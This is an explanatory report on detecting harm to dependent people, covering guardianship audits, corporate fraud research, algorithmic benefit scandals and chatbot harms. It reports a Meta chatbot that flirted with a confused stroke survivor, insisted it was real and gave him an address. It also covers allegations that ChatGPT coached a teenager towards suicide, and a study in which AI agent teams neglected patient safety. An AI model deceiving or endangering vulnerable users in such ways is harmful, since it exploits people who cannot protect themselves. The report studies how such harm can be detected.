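Undercover tests have an advantage over audits and claims searches because the investigators know the right answer in advance. Nobody knows how many dishonest guardians Minnesota's auditors miss, but GAO knew that its two applicants were fake and that every programme had let both through.

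The result is still easy to overstate, because GAO picked programmes for their weaknesses. Of the thirteen states with certification programmes, it avoided those that required several days of training and those that checked fingerprints, the latter partly because a check might have identified its own investigators. The four states it chose amount to three certifying bodies, since the same organisation certified the applicants for both Illinois and Nevada. North Carolina did not require certification.

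GAO also stopped before asking a judge to appoint either applicant. A company issuing a bond might have noticed the bad credit, though courts do not always check that a guardian has one. According to Brown, 13 states required an independent criminal background check before appointment. The test therefore shows that certification was a weak barrier in the states GAO tested, but not how many dishonest people got past it or what they did afterwards.

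Investigators could test other safeguards the same way. A court could slip a false invoice into a batch of accountings to see whether its auditors notice, and so measure their detection rate instead of guessing it. Posing as a person under guardianship would be much harder, because a court would have to take away the tester's rights. But a tester can easily play a confused user of an AI system.

### Choosing between the methods

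| | Matched hospital claims | Visits | Undercover tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone whose injury a hospital treats and bills | Anyone on the visitor's list | Nobody directly, since they test the safeguard |
| Main cost | Reading the medical files behind each flag | Travel and time for every person | A small team for each programme |
| False alarms | Four in five for general injuries, few for named abuse | Depend on the visitor's judgement | Almost none |
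| Harm it can reveal | Injuries, poisoning, sexual assault, severe neglect | Squalor, isolation, fear, neglect, some theft | Poor screening or checking |
| What it misses | Untreated injuries, most theft and emotional abuse | Harm that the guardian can hide for a day | Anything real guardians do after appointment |

For an adult with no family, visits seem to be the most valuable of the three checks, because they can reveal the widest range of harm and work even if no one has called a doctor. They are probably also the most expensive. A court that can't afford to visit everyone could use hospital claims to decide whom to visit first. It should still choose some people at random, because otherwise a guardian who keeps an adult away from hospitals would avoid visits as well.

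### Who may tell whom

Even a cheap match of records is impossible if one agency won't share its set. Connecticut's two departments belonged to the same state government, yet for years one paid the hospital bills while the other investigated injuries without seeing those bills.

The Privacy Act is the main obstacle to sharing records between the federal government and state courts. It generally forbids a federal agency to disclose personal records without the person's consent, unless the agency has published a notice that lists the disclosure as a "routine use" and the use is compatible with the reason it collected the information. In 2011, Social Security officials told GAO that they had no such notice covering state courts and did not consider the courts' use compatible. They also said that helping courts was outside the agency's mission, so it would have to charge them for the information,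 Brown reports.

The consent rule works badly in guardianship cases. A person with advanced dementia can't give meaningful consent, and whoever has authority to decide for them may be the guardian a judge is asking about. GAO recommended that Social Security do whatever was necessary to share the information, including asking Congress to change the law, but the agency did not say what it would do.

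The law only partly explains the lack of information sharing. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered courts' requests about veterans in guardianship cases and had data-sharing agreements with courts in two counties. Social Security let the department look up its beneficiaries, but did not seek similar access because it thought the benefit was too small to justify the cost.

Police often don't hear about confirmed abuse either. In the nursing home audit, HHS OIG looked at 69 cases of abuse that five state inspection agencies had substantiated. In 67 of them, the agencies hadn't reported their findings to local police, although the police already knew about some of the incidents. One agency believed state law forbade it to share its reports. Another called the police only about what it considered the most serious cases, and several assumed the nursing home would report the abuse.

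Courts and agencies also leave the checking to each other. The Office of Personnel Management, which pays federal pensions, sends its payees a short survey but exempts court-appointed guardians because it relies on local courts to monitor them. According to GAO, guardians made up 34% of the office's payees for people over 50. Poor communication between courts and federal agencies was a problem in 11 of GAO's 20 cases. In Connecticut, a court sent a lawyer to prison in February 2006 for stealing from people whose money she controlled as conservator. Social Security let her remain another person's payee until January 2010. By then she had served her sentence and pleaded guilty to a new set of thefts.

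## Fraud research: who finds fraud and how much is never found

Nobody has systematically counted how abuse by guardians is discovered, but researchers have done so for fraud inside companies and have also estimated how much of that fraud is never found. This work is useful here because a dishonest conservator does much the same thing as a dishonest bookkeeper.

### What fraud examiners report

The largest count is ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. Examiners described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people had defrauded the organisation they worked for, and said how each fraud first came to light:

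| How the fraud came to light | All cases | US and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 36% |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12% |
| Management review | 13% | 17% |
| Other internal checks, such as reconciling accounts | 15% | 17% |
| External audit | 2% | 2% |
| Accident, police, confession or other | 12% | 14% |

Tips have been the most common source in every edition since 1996, but this is weak evidence that complaints find fraud and checks don't, because the survey counts tips as one category and divides checks into several. Taken together, the organisations' own checks also found 43% of the frauds, and in the US and Canada they found more than tips did.

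External auditors did badly. They examined the financial statements of 83% of these organisations, but discovered only 2% of the frauds.

Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Banks gave 3%, and owners and shareholders, who usually bear the loss, gave 1%.

Frauds were smaller and shorter at organisations with a hotline. The median loss was $100,000 over 12 months, compared with $150,000 over 17 months elsewhere. It isn't clear how much of this the hotlines caused, because larger organisations were more likely to have one (about 85% of those with at least 100 employees, compared with 24% of smaller ones) and also had more of every other safeguard. Employee support programmes, which seem unlikely to detect more fraud, were associated with 36% lower losses, a slightly bigger difference than for hotlines.

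ACFE also overstates the effect of training. It reports that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to give a tip, because 71% of the employees who gave tips were trained. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained people even if the training did nothing. Allowing for this, employees gave about 1.2 times as many tips per case in organisations with training as in those without it.

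Each examiner reported the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. About 22% of the examiners were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors, which may have affected the shares. The survey also leaves out fraud at organisations too small to hire an examiner.

### Who exposed large corporate frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used public records instead of examiners' memories to study 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Nearly all such cases settle, so few courts ruled on whether there had been fraud.

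For each case, the researchers searched about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which had raised the problem earlier.

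In about 30% of the cases the company revealed the fraud itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
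| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | 7% |

Shareholders and law firms exposed most of the rest, and banks exposed none. Journalists' share rises to 24% when frauds are weighted by size. Reporters similarly prefer to cover guardians with many victims.

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by access to information and reward. An employee or industry regulator may come across a fraud in their normal work, but an outsider has to look for it. People who had to rely on outside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, and those who stood to make money by exposing it were 23 points more likely to do so.

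The best evidence about rewards comes from healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare companies did not face a larger share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards don't seem to have attracted many false accusations.

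Auditors, by contrast, had an incentive not to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Minnesota's court auditors don't have this problem, because conservators don't hire them.

Auditors also improved when more people expected them to find fraud. Their share of discoveries rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal and a 2002 auditing standard that gave them more responsibility for detecting it.

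### What whistleblowers lose and gain

At least 37% of the employees who exposed frauds in this study hid their identities. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters they wouldn't do it again.

Seventeen people is a small group, but Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers using more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act. More than a third of the employees said their company had fired them, about 16% described harassment, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

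Their annual income was up to 8.6%, or about $6,500, lower than that of similar colleagues, though the researchers had to estimate income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of that loss.

But $140,000 is an average, and a whistleblower may lose a job immediately and wait years to learn whether they will get a reward. Three successful cases in the earlier study took 5 to 10 years to settle. Both studies also leave out people who expected a bad outcome and stayed silent.

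Larger rewards seem to bring out more information. Dey and colleagues found that after appeals courts made these lawsuits more profitable, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more of them in the affected districts. The share that ended in a settlement also rose, which suggests the extra lawsuits were not baseless. Rewards may also deter fraud. According to Chicago Booth, Lee found that state whistleblower laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud at a company by 7%.

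A bookkeeper who reports a dishonest conservator risks the same retaliation, usually with no prospect of a reward. The False Claims Act rewards whistleblowers from money the government recovers, and a conservator who steals someone's savings has not defrauded the government. The Kansas couple who billed Medicare for sexual abuse might have been an exception, because an employee who knew about the law could have sought a reward for reporting them.

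### Estimating the fraud that nobody found

All these figures are shares of discovered fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud is detected. Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron and collapsed soon after it. About a fifth of large US public companies had been Andersen's clients, and all of them needed new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for old problems, as did reporters, investors and the companies' own directors.

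Suppose that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients. Then:

- discoveries per 100 ordinary companies = frauds per 100 companies × the ordinary detection rate
- discoveries per 100 former Andersen clients = frauds per 100 companies × 1

Dividing the first line by the second removes the unknown number of frauds:

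- ordinary detection rate = discoveries per 100 ordinary companies ÷ discoveries per 100 former Andersen clients

For example, if fraud were found at 2 in 100 ordinary companies and 6 in 100 former clients, the ordinary detection rate would be one third. This rate covers all detection channels combined.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so companies could not have improved their conduct in anticipation of the scrutiny.

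They estimate that 33% of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that somebody eventually exposed. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud, and that most of it was never discovered.

Although Andersen audited Enron, two findings support the first assumption, that its clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Its clients looked no worse on eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The difference in discoveries also disappeared after 2003, when the scrutiny had faded, whereas one would expect it to have lasted if Andersen's clients had simply been more dishonest.

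The second assumption is almost certainly false, because no scrutiny finds all fraud. About a quarter of the clients who changed firms even kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. The 33% estimate is therefore probably too high. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the ordinary detection rate would be about 26%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud. The 33% figure combines two measures, frauds that auditors exposed and corrections to published accounts, because new auditors were most likely to find those problems. The first measure includes only 21 cases, and the second includes errors that may not have been deliberate. For lawsuits alleging securities fraud of any kind, the estimate was 47%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detection rate at one quarter.

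*The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) gives a much lower figure. It uses statistical models to predict which companies were misreporting their finances, and estimates that regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of the companies that begin misreporting in ways that could be punished. The figure is lower partly because a fraud can come to light without a regulator punishing anyone.

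A study that Forbes (2020) describes found that the SEC had spotted about 34% of the errors that companies later corrected. This is close to the one-third estimate, but it isn't a detection rate because it counts only known errors.

### Does the estimate apply to guardianship?

A large company has thousands of employees who might notice fraud, and short sellers and journalists can benefit from exposing it. A person under guardianship may have one carer and no visitors. If two-thirds of fraud at large companies goes undiscovered despite all those observers, it would be surprising if a larger share of abuse under guardianship were found.

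Conservators also resemble executives more than ordinary employees, since they approve the spending, keep the records and write the report. In the ACFE survey, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by employees.

Still, a conservator's accounts are much simpler than Enron's, so theft should be easier to find. Having fewer observers also doesn't always lower the detection rate. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* gives a lower detection rate for smaller companies than for large ones when fraud is measured by securities lawsuits, but a higher rate when it is measured by corrections to accounts or by SEC enforcement.

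Dutch adolescents in care reported 29 times as much sexual abuse as professionals did. If the adolescents' answers were complete and accurate, the professionals knew about roughly 3% of the abuse. Sexual abuse is a different kind of harm from fraud, but the figure shows how low detection can be even when a child has a caseworker.

### A natural experiment for guardianship

A change of judge would be a closer equivalent to Andersen's collapse than the collapse of a guardianship company, because Andersen checked its clients' accounts, as judges check guardians' accounts. When a guardianship company collapses, new guardians also go through all its clients' accounts, but a company that failed because its owners stole from clients will have more theft than other companies.

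If a judge retired and the successor carefully reviewed every open guardianship, a researcher could compare the abuse found in those cases with the abuse found in other judges' cases over the same period. Something slightly similar happened when Ventura County's court replaced a judge, but the court did so only after reporters had sent it questions, so his cases were hardly typical. A lenient judge might also have made guardians bolder, which would violate the first assumption.

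A researcher could also use Minnesota's audit rules. Until 2018, the state's auditors examined a conservator's first accounting only if the conservator managed more than $3,000. People just above and just below that cutoff were probably much alike, so the researcher could compare how much exploitation came to light in the two groups. The result would apply only to people with very little money, and some conservators may have known about the cutoff.

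A court could get better evidence by choosing accounts for audit at random. Suppose a court with 2,000 conservatorships thoroughly audits 400 and finds exploitation in 12, or 3%. Over the same period, relatives, banks and others expose 8 cases among the other 1,600, or 0.5%. Dividing 0.5 by 3 gives an ordinary detection rate of about 17%. If the auditors caught only 60% of the exploitation in the accounts they examined, the ordinary detection rate would be about 10%. With so few cases, chance could easily halve or double the result, so several courts would need to combine their data.

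Auditors found exploitation in roughly 2% to 3% of the Minnesota accounts they examined, which provides part of what this calculation needs. The state still lacks a figure for how often relatives, banks and others expose exploitation in comparable unaudited accounts. To estimate how much physical abuse goes undiscovered, a court would have to send visitors to a random sample of people. Some would be too frightened or too ill to tell the visitor anything, so the estimated detection rate would probably still be too high.

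## How harm from AI systems to dependent people has come to light

In most documented cases where an AI system harmed a dependent person, that person or a relative noticed first. But the agency or company running the system often held records that would have revealed the problem, and sometimes its own staff or software had already flagged it. There are too few cases to give firm figures.

The best-documented cases involve government benefits systems in Arkansas and Australia. Both systems were simple by current standards (Arkansas used a flowchart and Australia used arithmetic), but court cases and inquiries have since established who knew what and when.

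### Arkansas: a formula for home care

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how much home care to give about 8,000 people with disabilities. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. After the change, they entered answers to a questionnaire into a computer, and the algorithm used about 60 items to sort each person into a category with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

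People noticed immediately, because their carers came less often. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, soon received complaints. One came from Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy who had fought the same department before over his hours of care. Legal Aid sued on behalf of Ledgerwood, whose care the state had cut by 43%, and Ethel Jacobs, whose care it had cut by 22% (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016).

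Neither the clients nor the nurses could explain the cuts, and De Liban learned how the algorithm worked only after he sued. In court, he asked one of its designers to work out Jacobs's category by hand. The designer did so, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The software's supplier had installed a version that ignored diabetes, which affected about 19% of the people in the programme. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which reduced hours for hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). The designer disputes that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York uses the same version.

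Checking one case by hand exposed a fault that both the department and its supplier had missed. The department could have checked 50 cases that way before it cut anyone's care.

Formal appeals helped very few people. De Liban writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 people faced cuts. At one point, 196 had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object.

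A judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm in May 2018 because it had not given the public adequate notice (Associated Press, 2018). The replacement it introduced in 2019 led to another lawsuit over cuts and a $460,000 settlement (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023). Legal aid lawyers have brought a similar case in Nebraska, *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* (National Health Law Program). In a state without such lawyers, the same errors could occur without a lawsuit to expose them.

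### Robodebt: the lawyers knew first

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. The law required officials to use a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the scheme took the total that an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earned $13,000 between July and December, then claimed benefits until June and correctly reported no wages. If her employer had listed her as employed all year, the system would spread the money over 26 fortnights and count $500 as unreported income for each fortnight on benefits. Unless she proved otherwise, she would have to repay money she had been entitled to.

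Government lawyers were the first people known to have spotted the problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, they advised that officials had to calculate overpayments from actual fortnightly income, according to Greggery's *Justice for Robodebt* (2023), a lecture by a barrister who assisted the royal commission on the scheme. The proposal ministers approved in March 2015 nevertheless said no change in the law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while preparing the proposal.

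Colleen Taylor, a staff member who checked people's benefits, noticed the problem next. She began warning her supervisor in early 2016 that averaging could create false debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who practically ignored her.

By then the department had automated more of the process, and complaints had risen sharply. A former official at the Commonwealth Ombudsman told the royal commission that this increase prompted the office to investigate, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog* (2023). The Ombudsman's report found flaws but did not call the averaging unlawful, and the government used it to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled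 the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman depended heavily on what the organisation under investigation chose to disclose, much as a court reviewing a conservator's accounting depends on the conservator.

Many people challenged their debts at a tribunal, but none of those cases reached the Federal Court. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought two cases there. Madeleine Masterton, the first client, sued, and the department then reduced her debt to zero, so the lawyers argued about whether the court still had anything useful to decide. The department couldn't do the same with the second client, Deanna Amato, and the government conceded shortly before her hearing. The scheme had unlawfully taken more than $750 million from 380,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

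Official checks detected this problem well before the public did, but the officials who could have stopped the scheme ignored or concealed the warnings. Complaints also failed to stop it until two people had lawyers who could take the government to court.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. A missing signature could cost a family a whole year's payments. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of 232 parents who used the same childminding agency and demanded back what it had paid them since 2012.

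AI was only part of this. The authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications staff should check, and the Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that this selection had discriminated by nationality. But officials themselves decided to stop payments to whole groups of parents before investigating them individually.

The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the case in 2014. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the National Ombudsman twice sent her back to the authority's own complaints department. He began investigating in November 2016 and published a critical report the following August.

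Officials had noticed the harm too. In 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had unknowingly broken a rule. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow her advice. She moved to another department and her team was gone soon afterwards, according to DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020). Parliament received the memo in October 2020, without its most important passages.

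Credit for exposing the scandal is hard to assign. In Utrecht University's *Searching for the truth together*, González Pérez credits two journalists and two members of parliament, and mentions whistleblowers. One of the journalists, Pieter Klein, says the truth would not have come out without González Pérez.

The Venice Commission (2021), a European body of legal experts, took a kinder view of official checks. It called the failures serious but pointed out that the Ombudsman and parliament eventually responded and that the law changed. This happened years after parents had started to object, and even then the government struggled to identify the victims. It paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

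### Thongbue Wongbandue

The people in these three cases could see that something had happened because a carer stopped coming or a demand for money arrived, but someone talking to a chatbot may see no such sign.

Horwitz (2025), in the Reuters article *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke. By early 2025 he was often confused and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, tried to book a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. On 25 March he began packing to visit a friend in New York City, where he had not lived for decades.

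His family could tell that something was wrong, and Linda thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She put him on the phone with their daughter, took him on an errand and hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a university car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

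The day after the fall, the family searched his phone. They found nothing helpful in his calls and texts, but on Facebook Messenger they found messages from "Big sis Billie", which his daughter recognised as an AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, had created the chatbot persona itself.

The whole conversation was only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue wrote that he was confused and had suffered a stroke. The chatbot flirted with him, suggested meeting, and gave him an address and a door code. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it told him it was. A notice at the top labeled the messages as AI-generated, but it scrolled off the screen after the first few messages.

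Wongbandue's relatives were attentive and suspected a trick on the day itself, but they did not find his conversation with the chatbot until he was on life support. Anyone at Meta could have read it in five minutes. Meta declined to comment on his death, and there is no public sign that it had noticed a problem.

Its rules may help to explain why. Horwitz also saw an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what the chatbots could do. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, did not require the chatbots to give accurate information, and did not restrict them from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. A reviewer who checked Wongbandue's messages against these rules would apparently have found no violations.

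Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, but did not change the rules allowing romantic role-play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tried the chatbots. They still flirted and often suggested meeting in person, and Big sis Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar.

### How parents found their children's chats

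Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to The Public's Radio, his parents had no idea he was in crisis, and found long conversations with ChatGPT when they looked through his phone afterwards. His father told a Senate committee that ChatGPT had spent months coaching his son towards suicide (Raine, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). The parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, arguing that it directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

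Two mothers at the same hearing had sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Ars Technica's *After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports that one of them, who testified as Jane Doe, found her son's chats after she took away his phone. The other, Megan Garcia, sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died. Her lawyers have seen all his chats, but she testified that she has not been able to read his last words because the company treats the chats as confidential trade secrets.

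Relatives can detect this kind of harm only if they can read the conversation. A parent with the child's unlocked phone can read it, but one who has to ask the company for it may need a lawyer.

### What the companies' own monitoring found

OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). His parents say in their lawsuit that these systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline, Courthouse News reports.

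OpenAI said in August 2025 that it flagged messages in which users threatened to harm others, but that it did not refer conversations about self-harm to the police, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). People may confide in a chatbot because it is private, and a police visit could make a crisis worse. But Adam's parents lived in the same house as him and still did not know.

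An AI provider can also search for problems without waiting for anyone to complain. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show how many of these users ChatGPT harmed, and people outside the company cannot easily check it.

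Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private lawsuits are under way. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

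OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Parental controls need a parent to set them up, so they offer little to an adult with dementia or to a child whose carer is the problem. Neither the states' main allegations nor OpenAI's reply shows how much harm the company's monitoring finds or misses.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, may learn more. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, October 2026). Legal pressure can expose errors, as it did in Arkansas, where De Liban needed a lawsuit to reveal them.

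### Toys and personal agents

Consumer groups have found unsafe AI toys by talking to them. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund reported that a teddy bear called Kumma had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics in detail. The manufacturer, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI, whose model the toy used, cut off its access. The tests did not show that any child had come to harm, but the testers found the fault without relying on a complaint from a young child, who might not have known that anything was wrong.

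Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf, could also do financial harm. Some agents released in 2026, such as OpenAI's Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. This gives them some of a conservator's powers without a court appointment or an annual accounting. No well-documented case seems to have emerged yet of an agent misusing the money of someone with dementia. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a daughter who sees a strange purchase on her father's statement may blame a scammer or her father's memory, and the purchase would look to the bank like a payment he had authorised.

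### Counting who noticed first

The cases above give nine findings, which sort roughly as follows:

| First known to notice | Findings | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 4 | Wongbandue, Raine, Garcia, Doe |
| The people affected | 2 | Arkansas, the Netherlands |
| Officials or staff | 1 | Robodebt |
| Reporters | 1 | Meta's rules on romantic chats with children |
| Outside testers | 1 | Kumma |
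| The company's monitoring | 0 | Or 1, if the flags on Adam Raine's messages count |

Relatives rank first in detecting harm only because each case counts once. Counting people harmed would put officials first, because Robodebt would outweigh all the other cases. The Raine case could also be classified differently. His parents were the first people known to have understood what was happening, but OpenAI's software had flagged the messages while he was alive, so the company detected the problem first if a flag that nobody acts on counts as detection.

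The count also does not measure how often harm is detected, because it includes only cases that became known. All four cases in which a chatbot allegedly harmed a particular person became known because relatives gave interviews, testified or sued.

### Why incident databases have the same problem

Several organisations, including the OECD, keep databases of harm from AI, built largely from press reports. The OECD's entry on Wongbandue, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), is dated 14 August 2025, the day Reuters published the story, although he had died on 28 March. If his family had decided to grieve in private, the database would probably have no entry on his death.

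An invented example shows how strong this filter could be. Suppose chatbots seriously harm 1,000 people with dementia. Someone looks through the phone in 400 cases and connects the harm to the chatbot in 200 of them. Of those 200 families, 40 are willing to talk publicly, and 20 find a reporter who publishes the story. The database would then contain 20 cases, and none would involve the 600 people who had nobody to look through their phones.

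A researcher who studied those 20 cases would conclude that relatives detect this kind of harm, just as someone who read only newspaper stories about guardians might conclude that most dishonest guardians are professionals. The cases would leave out people who live alone and people whose guardian controls the phone. They might also leave out children in out-of-home care, because the carer who can look at the child's phone may have no right to sue, and the parent who would sue may never see it.

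The press is also more likely to report deaths and cases involving famous companies. A chatbot that wrongly tells a confused woman she has already taken her tablets could seriously harm her without anyone thinking of it as an AI incident.

Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Megan Garcia told senators she had spoken to parents across the country whose children had been harmed by chatbots, and that her son's death was not a rare or isolated case. She may well be right, but the parents who contact her are the ones who found the chats, so their number can't show how many other parents never found them.

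## Designing independent detection for AI systems that serve people who cannot complain

A detection system that protects dependent users has to find harm even when nobody will look through their phones. The failures of guardianship and foster care suggest most of what such a system would need. But AI systems differ from guardians in ways that affect which checks are worthwhile.

### How AI systems differ from guardians

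Harm is in some ways easier to find in an AI system than in a guardianship. Software can record every word of a conversation as it happens, whereas a conservator writes the accounting that the court reads. Testers can also put the same question to a chatbot a hundred times, which nobody can do with a guardian. A fault in a chatbot may affect thousands of people in the same way, so one tester can find it for all of them. The provider can then correct it for every user at once, while a court has to replace dishonest guardians one at a time.

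Other differences make harm harder to find. A court can at least try to list the people it has placed under guardianship, but nobody has a list of people with dementia who use chatbots, and some of them have no diagnosis. Theft also leaves money missing from an account, which an auditor can look for, but financial records won't show that a chatbot has encouraged a lonely man to distrust his daughter.

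A provider's routine review may work better than routine court review did, because a provider can have complete logs. Minnesota's auditors found problems because they had bank statements, and a full log is more like a bank statement than like a conservator's accounting. But the log helps only if someone reads it with sensible rules and then acts. OpenAI's software flagged Adam Raine's messages, but his parents never knew, and Meta's rules apparently allowed what its chatbot wrote to Thongbue Wongbandue. A log also covers only the conversation, so it can record that a chatbot told a woman to take her tablets but not that she had already taken them that morning.

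### One person with access and authority

The people who exposed abuse by guardians, like the nephew in the Oveross case, often had access to records and some standing to use them. A dependent user could have a monitor with similar access and standing. The monitor would be a named person, employed by neither the provider nor the carer, who could read the user's records, talk to the user, and order the provider to switch off a feature during an investigation.

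An experiment with AI agents suggests why it helps to ask one named person, rather than everyone, to look out for harm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

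The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so more capable models were not consistently better or worse in teams.

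Agents in teams often worked only on their own part. Three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task: whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points on average, although results were uneven on two of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable arrangement and raised the share by about 32 points.

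These agents were writing software and all ran on Claude models, so the result may not carry over to human officials. But officials behave similarly. Federal agencies have relied on local courts to watch guardians, and state inspectors have assumed that nursing homes would call the police.

Most of the confirmed exploiters in Minnesota's audits were relatives, so being related to the user does not make someone a safe monitor. The monitor should be someone other than the carer, and alerts should not go only to whoever controls the user's phone or money. Officials are not automatically safer, since the county's protective services in the Lieberman case had employed two people who stole from clients. Sending each serious alert to two people who do not work together would make it harder for either of them to suppress it.

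### Logs that the provider cannot rewrite

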